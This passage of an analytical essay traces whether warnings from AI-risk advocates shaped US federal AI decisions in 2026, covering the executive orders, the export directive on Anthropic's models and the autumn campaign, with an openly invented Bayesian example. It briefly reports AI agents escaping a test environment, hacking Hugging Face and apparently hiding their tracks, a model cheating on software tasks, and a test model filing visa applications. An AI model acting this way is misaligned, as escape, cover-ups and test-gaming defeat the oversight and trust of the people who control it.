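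4. The experts act early, while the terms of the debate are still open, or in a technical phase of policymaking.
5. They have high professional standing and are more united than their competitors.

In 2020 Belfield judged that all five conditions broadly favoured the AI community. He expected its opportunity for influence to shrink, but not disappear, as the subject became more familiar and more political. But the community he described was much larger than the risk advocates and included engineers who opposed their employers' military contracts. He also loosened the third condition, which in Cross's table refers to natural systems, such as the environment, as opposed to social ones. Software that people build, sell and misuse fits his version better than hers.

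Risk advocates in 2026 met some of these conditions better than others. Mythos made officials uncertain, and tests of its hacking ability produced numerical results. Loss of control is much harder to measure, and the administration was not a friendly institution, since it had promised deregulation. The advocates also disagreed about remedies and faced opponents of equal standing, such as LeCun. If the theory is right, they should have had more success with testing for hacking than with measures against loss of control.

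Cross also reports that critics of the theory think it exaggerates experts' access to power, and that some suspect experts of pursuing their own interests. She writes that an epistemic community loses authority if its policy goals come from anything other than its expertise. Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture therefore threatens Anthropic's standing as an expert, whether or not it is true.

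### A worked example with invented numbers

Evidence often points in both directions, and investigators can combine it using Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability. Suppose an investigator is comparing two rival claims: that there would have been no release oversight in 2026 without advocacy, and that it would have come anyway. She starts with odds of one to one. For each new piece of evidence, she estimates how likely she would be to find it if each claim were true, divides the first probability by the second, and multiplies the odds by the result.

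The next two discoveries and their numbers are invented. First, she finds that an early draft of the June order copied a paragraph from an advocacy group. She thinks there was a 30% chance of finding this if oversight depended on advocacy and a 10% chance if oversight was coming anyway. The first chance is three times the second, so her odds that oversight depended on advocacy go from even to three to one, or a probability of 75%.

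Then she finds an older memo in which security officials, who had never dealt with advocates, propose reviewing new models. She puts the chance of such a memo at 10% if oversight depended on advocacy and 40% if it did not, a ratio of one quarter. Multiplying her earlier odds of three to one by one quarter gives 0.75 to one, or a probability of about 43% that oversight depended on advocacy.

Other investigators might accept both documents and every number except the estimate of how often officials who were going to act anyway would copy a paragraph from an advocacy group.

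| Assumed chance of copying if oversight was coming anyway | Ratio for the copied paragraph | Probability after the paragraph | Probability after both documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 94% | 79% |
| 10% | 3 | 75% | 43% |
| 25% | 1.2 | 55% | 23% |

Someone who thinks that busy drafters copy whatever text is available ends at 23%, while someone who thinks that they copy only from people they rely on ends at 79%. The result also depends on the starting probability. An investigator who began at 20% instead of 50% and used the middle row would end at about 16%. The calculation can't settle such disagreements, but people can use it to find exactly which assumption they disagree about.

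Multiplying in this way is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. If two newspapers report the copied paragraph but both heard of it from the same official, counting both reports would wrongly raise the probability from 75% to 90%.

### Shared causes and shared credit

A final figure of 43% would be the probability that oversight depended on advocates, not their share of the credit. Oversight might have depended on something else too.

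Suppose officials would have overseen releases only if they had both a frightening model and a ready proposal, and only advocates could have supplied the proposal. Advocacy would then have been necessary for oversight but not sufficient, since the proposal would have gone unused until the model appeared. That would explain how the warnings that circulated from 2023 to 2025 could have been essential to the interventions of 2026 without being enough to produce them.

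In this case there is no correct way to divide the credit. Removing either the proposal or the model would remove all of the oversight, so each accounts for 100% of the result, and the two figures add up to 200%. Credit can be divided when contributions are separate, as when two donors give $60 and $40 towards a $100 bill. People may agree to split the credit for a policy equally, but that is a decision about fairness rather than a finding about what happened.

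The opposite problem arises when either of two causes would have been enough. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and Amazon then reported a jailbreak of the model. Suppose that either the agency's pressure or Amazon's report alone would have produced the June directive. Removing just one would leave the directive in place, so a simple counterfactual test would give the absurd result that neither caused it. Process tracing is more useful here because it can show which one the officials acted on. Removing both would show whether the directive needed at least one of them.

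### Where the explanations disagree

Four questions about the record separate the explanations most clearly.

1. **What moved the decisions?** Process tracing suits this question. If officials acted on test results and a jailbreak report, and would have done so whoever had developed the model, the argument from capability gains. If they relied on the advocates' warnings or proposals, or would not have noticed the danger without Anthropic's announcement, one of the arguments that blame the warnings gains.
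2. **What did stronger warnings achieve?** If advocacy drives policy, then officials should have tightened oversight when the warnings grew louder, unless opponents or events pushed the other way. If they did little until a new incident occurred, the incident is the likelier cause.
3. **Do the rules match the proposals?** A close match is only modest evidence of influence, because other people may have wanted the same rules. Distinctive details that appeared first in an advocate's proposal would count for more, and a poor match would make it hard to argue that advocates designed the policy.
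4. **Did money and staff give advocates access?** Spending alone proves little. Dür cites a study of 98 American policy issues in which a group's financial resources were a weak predictor of its success. The argument for organised influence needs evidence that money or former colleagues brought advocates to the people who decided, before they decided.

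## What the record of the federal decisions of April to July 2026 shows

The public record of these decisions is incomplete, which limits process tracing. The main documents are the June order, a leaked draft of it, the letter that imposed the June directive, and the companies' statements. A few people have given accounts under their own names, including Sacks, Musk and a senior Commerce Department official. Most of the evidence about who persuaded whom comes from unnamed sources, many of whom belonged to a faction in the dispute.

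### The turn towards review

Officials knew about Mythos by February, two months before Anthropic announced it, according to an unnamed official in a Politico story retold in The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*. The Daily Beast does not explain how they learned of it. Soon after the April announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting and warned them about the model's apparent ability to find flaws in the world's software (Fortune, 2026).

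Accounts differ on when work on an executive order began. Fortune dates the plans to after Anthropic's April announcement. But one official in the Politico story said in late May that the order had been in development for months, and only six weeks separate 7 April from 21 May. The official may have been speaking loosely. If the work began in February or March, the public announcement cannot have started it, although a private warning from the company could have.

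On his first day in office, Trump had promised to free AI companies from constraints. By early May, about 15 months later, his staff had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Unnamed people at the companies told Axios that they were cooperating, partly because the leading developers hoped to avoid "more draconian steps". The White House's cyber office was also working on a framework under which the Pentagon would test models for safety before federal, state and local governments used them. An unnamed White House official dismissed talk of executive orders as speculation.

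Politico's sources described three camps inside the administration. Sacks wanted as few rules as possible. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to let the government look at new models voluntarily. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, and his research chief, Emil Michael, thought that this did not go far enough. One official called these two "AI hawks who are afraid of it", but the fear was that someone would use AI for "nefarious purposes" or that China would get hold of it. Hegseth had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The camp that wanted the strictest oversight was therefore in open conflict with the company best known for warning about AI, so its members are unlikely to have belonged to a network of Anthropic's friends.

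The testing agreements that CAISI announced on 5 May are the best-documented step of the spring, but they provide the least evidence about causes. In a statement carried by MeriTalk, CAISI's new director, Chris Fall, explained them as a matter of "independent, rigorous measurement science" and its use for national security. The agreements brought three more companies into a practice that the government had begun in 2024. If risk advocates contributed to this step, they probably did so when the government first set up its testing body, not in the weeks after Mythos appeared.

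### The order that Trump called off

The draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May soon leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints it in full. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Agencies would measure only the models' hacking ability. Under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorised compulsory licensing.

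Cairncross, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the staff secretary Will Scharf briefed Sacks on this text. He signalled that he could accept it, according to the Washington Post, as summarised in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. On Wednesday night he began to object. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) quotes a senior White House official who said that Sacks telephoned the president on Thursday morning without telling even his own staff, "and derailed it". Frazier and Rozenshtein put the cancellation about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

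Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that federal review would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. He did not respond to Politico's request for comment, so this version of his argument comes from other people, some of whom he had just embarrassed. But Trump repeated the main argument within hours, telling reporters the same morning that he did not want to do anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. Several outlets also reported Sacks's call, either independently or from overlapping sources, so this link is among the best supported in the record.

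The evidence about the other callers is weaker. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Zuckerberg had also called Trump and helped change his mind. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk called this false and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump afterwards. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which does not settle whether Trump had already decided. Both men had a reason to deny stopping a popular measure, but their denials are the only accounts from named sources.

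Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that opponents also appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and to members of Vance's staff who wanted AI development to go faster. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order, and OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had publicly supported working with the government on safe releases the week before.

Many in the industry wanted a milder scheme rather than none. Three people told Cai and colleagues that industry officials had asked for 14 days of government access instead of 90. One said the officials had also asked for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. Four people blamed the delay partly on the chief executives who could not attend.

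The remark that the order was "just something doomers wanted" comes from one unnamed person, whom Axios calls only a "source familiar". The same person said that Sacks "hated" the order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) later attributed the remark to Sacks, and The Decoder attributed it to a government official. The Axios report supports neither attribution, and Sacks is an unlikely source because the speaker referred to him in the third person.

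The remark is poor evidence of influence. The speaker was hostile to the order and may have wanted to discredit it by linking it to unpopular people. It is also unclear whether the speaker was describing Trump's view or only their own. At most, the remark shows that someone close to the decision saw the order as the advocates' project, and that this counted against it. The order's supporters inside the White House, who also spoke anonymously, described it as protection against "bad actors".

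### The order that Trump signed

The White House published the signed version as Executive Order 14409. Compared line by line, its text is almost the same as the leaked draft's, although reporters described it as "narrowed" or "scaled-back". Apart from small changes of wording, the drafters only cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

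*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that Sacks had won the shorter period, a voluntary framework and an agreement that the order should cover only advanced models. Most of these terms were already in the draft that he had stopped. The article also reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the language against licensing.

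| Provision | May draft | Signed order | Whom unnamed sources credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days | Sacks; industry had asked for 14 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Sacks |
| Clause on licensing | Authorises none | Same wording | Sacks and Baasch |
| Models covered | "Covered frontier models" only | Same | Sacks |
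| Who decides which models count | Director of the NSA | Same | Industry, which wanted the intelligence agencies to lead |
| Commerce Department's role | Director of NIST consulted | Secretary consulted, through the director of NIST | No one |

Sacks may have won these points in earlier negotiations over a text that has not leaked. Axios reports that some participants wanted to make the system compulsory, and he could have helped to defeat them before the draft reached its final form. He could not have won these points between 21 May and 2 June, because by then the only point left to win was the number of days.

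Sacks praised the signed order because, he said, it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, as NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports, but the text is weaker than that. The clause begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize", so officials can't use the section as authority for such a system, but they keep any power they already have. A later section of the order, as published by the White House, says that nothing in the order impairs the authority that other laws give to a department, and the Commerce Department relied on such a law ten days after the signing.

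Trump apparently changed his mind because his aides persisted and enough AI companies consented. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which relies on two officials and other unnamed people, reports that Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the proposal. Senior aides told Trump that he could not put off a framework indefinitely. Executives at several of the largest AI companies made a similar case to the administration, because their models would only become more powerful. On Monday 1 June, Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting, which Sacks joined by telephone. Trump approved the order that night, satisfied that enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

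WIRED calls the result a victory for Wiles, while Axios's source credited Sacks with the concessions. Each account probably came from people who favoured the person it credits. The two are largely compatible, since the aides got their order and the sceptics got a shorter wait. Bessent had another reason to want a decision. He hoped to discuss a similar framework with China, and those talks could not start until the administration had settled its own policy.

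The order gave the officials who had pushed for it a part in carrying it out. The Treasury was to run a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the Treasury's role as a sign of concern for the financial sector and of Bessent's activity since the spring. It also notes that offices with more expertise in computer security received only consulting roles. These arrangements were also in the May draft, so they reflect who had influence in April and May rather than who won the argument at the end of May.

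### The June directive

Security officials continued to press for control after the signing. On 5 June the administration issued a national security memorandum on AI. According to Just Security, one provision aims to prevent companies from disabling or substantially changing, without the government's knowledge and approval, any AI system that the armed forces depend on. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was giving Mythos to another 150 organisations, and the NSA was reportedly already asking for emergency export controls.

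Even so, the government did not object to the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the date several times. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. Officials acted three days after the launch, so whatever they already thought of the model's abilities does not by itself explain the timing.

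That was a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call already scheduled on another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent directly. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all companies' frontier models. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. Amazon had reason to make its part look accidental, since it had invested billions in Anthropic.

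Axios reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, which makes the contact sound more deliberate. It also reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* cites a person who told Reuters that Jassy was "among tech leaders" who raised concerns, though this may be the same information from the same source. None of these reports names the other five companies. They could have been worried customers, security firms or Anthropic's competitors, and the explanation from company interests depends a good deal on which they were.

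Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours, starting early that day, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on X that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused", according to the Miami Herald.

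The accounts agree that officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before they ordered anything, and that Amodei argued with them. He and his colleagues said the technique was simple and did not expose a real flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that this showed a "lack of seriousness" and that a pause or a quick repair would have prevented the order. If so, the directive resulted from how Amodei and his colleagues responded on the telephone as well as from the finding itself.

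Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 that afternoon. Bloomberg later obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces part of Bloomberg's report. "Until further notice", the company had to apply for an individual licence before making either model available outside the United States or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

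Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. A ban covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

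Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives two reasons to doubt the legal basis of Lutnick's letter. The regulation he cited concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his letter also covered citizens of every friendly country. The government would also have to show that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. The rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer and never sees the model's weights or code, and the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as a release.

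Commerce could have replied that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic had often warned that Chinese laboratories were doing this. Its warnings could have helped the government's case in court, although they concerned copying by competitors, not catastrophe. The essay rejects this argument because export rules already exempt one form of software even though people can, with effort, convert it back into its original code.

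Lutnick's use of export control law is weak evidence of what he feared. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone, including Americans, and only later restricted access by nationality. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that the government wanted the model withdrawn and used export control because it was available. An official had told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks. That reason has more to do with hackers in general than with China.

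Few people seem to have taken part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). His statement is among the most reliable in the record because he made it in public about his own department, and it was awkward for the department. The agencies with the most knowledge of hacking therefore never had to agree formally that the danger justified the directive, though his statement does not rule out informal pressure from the NSA or the Treasury.

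### GPT-5.6 and the end of the restrictions

OpenAI had been discussing the release of GPT-5.6 with officials for weeks when the government asked for a delay. The request came from Cairncross's office and the White House science office under Kratsios, according to reporting by The Information summarised in Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*. After OpenAI shared a plan for a gradual release, Lutnick called Altman and advised him to hold off on even that until other agencies had approved it. Less than two weeks earlier, Lutnick had restricted Anthropic's models without any formal review by other agencies.

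Altman told his staff about the request on 24 June. According to The Information, he wrote in a memo the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later, and OpenAI made the model public two weeks after the memo. The memo is better evidence than most because Altman was describing his own dealings and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's control over his product.

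The only reported reason for the request was that GPT-5.6 had hacking abilities like those of Mythos. An official had earlier told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Officials had therefore made one company's model the threshold for the whole industry before the classified tests required by the June order existed.

By then pressure to lift the June directive had grown. On 18 June, six days after Lutnick sent the directive, members of the House wrote to Commerce with questions about it. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), based its description of the order on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts. A software company filed a lawsuit on 23 June. Anthropic's technical staff had meanwhile travelled to Washington for talks, which at first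 produced no agreement.

The government allowed the model with weaker safeguards to return first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick let organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that his department had assessed "diversion risks", an export-control term for the chance that goods end up with someone other than the approved user. Fable 5, which had far stronger safeguards but was meant for the public, stayed off the market for a few more days. Officials who feared loss of control would have had little reason to bring back Mythos 5 first.

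Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic agreed to collaborate on future releases, look for security risks in its models, and tell the government about malicious activity. The last two commitments concern people who might misuse a model.

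### Who appears at each step

Anthropic is the only risk advocate with a visible part in these decisions. Its executives were among the people officials briefed in the spring, and it supported the order. An organisation that fears catastrophe therefore had the chance to put its ideas to the people drafting the policy. That passes a hoop test, which is necessary to show influence but doesn't prove it, and Google and OpenAI had the same chance. None of these accounts places a campaign group, an effective-altruist donor or an academic risk advocate in a meeting with the officials who decided. When Trump cancelled the signing, Axios described people who had been pushing for regulation in Washington as onlookers who had been relieved to see action and were now disappointed.

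The wording of the order gives Anthropic a somewhat stronger claim. Under the order, selected partners receive a dangerous model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure, which is also how Anthropic had handled Mythos Preview in April. We would expect this resemblance if the indirect path was at work, but it is not conclusive, because an official in April 2026 could have found a similar scheme in at least three other places. OpenAI ran its own programme of trusted access. Frazier and Rozenshtein say that the provision resembles a "kick the tires" period that Frazier had proposed with Dean Ball, who had advised Trump and was not campaigning about the risk of human extinction. CAISI had been testing unreleased models for almost two years.

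Security officials appear more often. Cairncross helped to write the order, helped to revive it and ran one of the two offices that asked OpenAI to wait. The NSA received the power to decide which models are covered, and reportedly wanted export controls before Amazon said anything. Bessent, whose main concern was the banks, was involved in the April meeting, the revival of the order and the events leading to the directive. His recorded views also come closest to the advocates', because he spoke in the spring of something "10 times worse than Covid". But he feared a biological disaster, and the testing under the order he worked for covers only hacking.

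Companies took part in every decision, though rarely on the same side. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a voluntary review, other companies obtained a shorter one, and Sacks used the industry's complaints to stop it for twelve days. Amazon's report comes closest in the record to being the decisive cause of a single step. Officials who had let Fable 5 go on sale on Tuesday were demanding its removal by Friday, and nobody has identified any other new information that reached them in between. The NSA was already pressing for controls, so an order might still have come later without Amazon's report, but probably not that week and perhaps not in that form.

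### Hacking, and very little else

No official in these accounts, named or unnamed, gives human extinction or loss of control as a reason for any of the five decisions. The order limits its tests to "advanced cyber capabilities". Lutnick's letter cites foreign military intelligence, and the sources who explained the request to OpenAI talked about hacking. The Pentagon's hawks, whom a colleague called afraid of AI, were worried about what people would do with it.

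Officials had opportunities to mention the danger of losing control of AI. Two days before the directive, Amodei's essay had listed it among the dangers that needed compulsory testing. Around the time GPT-5.6 appeared, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, said that the top model in the series cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. The Center for AI Safety reported METR's concern that future models might become better at hiding such behaviour. An administration worried about loss of control could have cited METR's finding as a reason for keeping the model back, but the reported reason did not change.

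This silence about extinction is limited evidence. An official who privately feared extinction would still have had good reason to talk about hacking, because there were test results to cite and laws that mention national security. But that does not explain why the anonymous sources were silent too, since they needed no legal basis for what they told reporters. Opponents of the order also had a strong motive to expose any colleague who talked about extinction, since they were already using "doomers" as an insult, but they produced only one remark, which does not name anyone.

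If the claim of organised influence were right, the restrictions should have dealt with loss of control to some extent, but the federal decisions did not. This is strong evidence against the version in which a network wrote the policy. It is weaker evidence against the indirect path, which requires only that officials were alarmed about Mythos. The evidence for legitimation is mixed. Nobody in the record quotes Amodei to justify an order, but the case against Fable 5 used Anthropic's own reasoning. The company had said that a model like Mythos was too dangerous for the public without safeguards, and officials acted when someone told them that the safeguards had failed.

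### Records that could change the picture

Earlier drafts of the June order would show whether the section on frontier models existed before April and where its language came from. Comments that companies sent to the White House could show whether the industry proposed the NSA's role. Telephone records for 20 and 21 May would show whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before he decided.

The most useful evidence about the directive would be Amazon's report and the names of the other companies that called. If several of them sold competing models, the case that company interests led to the directive would be much stronger. The lawsuit of 23 June might have forced the government to explain its decision, but the government lifted the restrictions a week later, and courts often dismiss a case once the dispute has ended. Commerce's file may be thin, because a decision made without formal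 review by other agencies produces fewer memos. If the file is thin, finding no mention of risk advocates in it would be only weak evidence that they had no influence.

If the NSA put its request for export controls in writing, that document could be the most important evidence. The agency's staff had used Mythos themselves, and if they based the request on their own tests, the argument from capability is much stronger. If they based it on Anthropic's public statements about the danger, the company's warnings reached the part of the government that was pushing hardest for the restrictions.

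## What happened when the warnings were loudest, from July to November 2026

The government withdrew its last restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June. Over the next five months, people who build AI warned of catastrophe more loudly than ever, so these months test whether louder warnings bring stricter rules. Inaction by the president would be stronger evidence that they don't than inaction by Congress, because the June directive took effect within hours, while Congress seldom passes a contested law in five months.

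### The campaign

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter of warning. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz describe more than 1,300 computer scientists who called for the industry to slow down and the government to step in. Their higher figure probably includes later signatures. The signatories deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's letter to Franklin Roosevelt about nuclear weapons.

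In September the engineer Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, claimed to be deeply concerned while speeding towards "superhuman systems that can hack anything". Around the same time Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems' goals in line with people's, put the risk of mass extinction within a decade above 10%.

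Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace followed on Saturday 12 September. Musk answered "Dario is right", and Altman also supported the essay. Altman wrote the next night that competitive pressure should never "justify recklessness", according to Scripps News. Within days the Future of Life Institute brought Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to a "pro-human assembly" in Washington. More than a million people have signed the resulting declaration, which asks, among other things, that AI stay under meaningful human control.

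The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, but now they were asking for government involvement and discussing a slowdown of their own work. Musk, who was close to the president, also supported the campaign. Trump had dropped the May signing after calls from people he knew, and in September the advocates had someone he listened to on their side.

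### The attacks on real systems

Other things changed besides the warnings. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from the environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. According to Sanger and Volz, the agents appeared to conspire to hide their tracks.

If the rules had become much stricter afterwards, nobody could have said whether the break-in or the letter and essay had caused the change. The break-in may also have caused some of the warnings. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Scripps News that the companies had thought they had their systems under control until the agents got out.

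The warnings and the attack both created pressure for stricter rules, so the weak federal response is evidence that neither had much influence. It also counts against the argument from capability. Tests of a model's capabilities had alarmed officials enough to change policy in the spring, and if danger alone were enough to make governments act, an actual attack should have led to a stronger response.

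Other pressures worked against oversight. Trump was preparing to receive China's leader, Xi Jinping, and regarded the AI race with China as the deciding issue. A weak response might therefore mean that the warnings had some effect but rivalry with China cancelled it.

### The president's response

On Thursday 10 September, a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, adding that he was concerned about what would happen if the United States did not win. Sanger and Volz contrast this with the "1 percent doctrine" of Vice President Dick Cheney, who held after the 2001 attacks that the government must act even on a remote chance of nuclear terrorism. Hubinger's estimate was more than ten times that 1 percent. But officials will act on an estimate like his only if they believe it, and many computer scientists think such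 warnings are inflated.

Amodei's essay did not change the president's answer. The following Monday, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also argued that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies. The June directive supports that claim because it relied on an existing law, and a president with such power can refuse new rules without giving up control.

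On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who still used the old term "THE ENEMY". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute, places no obligations on companies and contains no penalties. The order does start a 60-day process to draft a new legal definition, which could change which products existing laws cover, but only if Congress adopts it. Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* reports that Trump first suggested the term to allay the concerns that AI leaders had raised about risk. If so, the warnings did produce a federal policy, though not one that anyone had requested.

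The same day, he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) lists the company heads as Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's Sundar Pichai. The companies promised to have internal and external auditors assess their safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing" by the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance told the audience the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

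Arnold & Porter warns companies not to dismiss the accord, because voluntary commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for firms that did not sign. Still, the government's new measures became milder while the warnings grew louder. The accord places a lighter burden on developers than the government did in June, when officials decided which customers could use GPT-5.6.

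On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said its task was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in the technology and to protect the interests of all Americans, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

The force first met formally on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account, reported by Bloomberg, in which members discussed no new laws or rules. They did commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

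No official had cited loss of control as a reason for any of the federal decisions between April and July, and now it was on the agenda of a presidential task force. Advocates could take some encouragement from that. But the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and the task force's leaders responded by warning companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, one of the officials whom a colleague had called "AI hawks" in May, is to build a system for reporting hacks, jailbreaks and similar events. All of this is what one would expect from officials reacting to incidents, whether or not they had read Amodei's essay.

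The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is another of the force's leaders. An investigation can enforce existing laws, but it does not create a duty to test a model or delay its release.

Trump kept to his position after his party lost the midterm elections. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said people needed to watch the technology and be careful with it. He then said the United States opposed any form of strict regulation and would not allow it, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*.

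Former officials told Sanger and Volz that people in the White House and elsewhere in the administration saw a need for action on AI safety but did not want to cross Trump. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, spoke of "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He said that technology executives call Trump when they hear of a policy they dislike, and that the policy is then changed or dropped. Garcia spoke under his own name, which makes his account more credible, but he left before the September campaign, so he had seen only the earlier pattern first-hand. His account suggests that warnings can fail even when they persuade many people in an administration, because the president can overrule them.

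The administration was still willing to use compulsory measures that autumn. In late October the New York Times reported on Jensen Huang's close relationship with a woman whom American officials considered a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a data centre company suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on such chips abroad, and a week later it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives this chronology. The binding rule came less than three weeks after the spy scandal, whereas ten weeks of talk about extinction had produced only a promise and a new name. This sequence doesn't establish that the scandal caused the rule, which Commerce may already have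 been preparing.

### Congress listened more than it legislated

Members and aides of both parties told Sanger and Volz that until September, many lawmakers had noticed AI mainly because the public disliked data centres. Coxon's resignation changed that within days. Democrats and some Republicans issued statements and proposed investigations, and some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports. Unlike the president, many members visibly reacted to the campaign itself.

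Bills followed quickly. On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. It defines superintelligence by a list of abilities that closely match the fears of risk advocates, such as speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. Other members proposed a compulsory "kill switch" and criminal penalties for deploying unauthorised systems.

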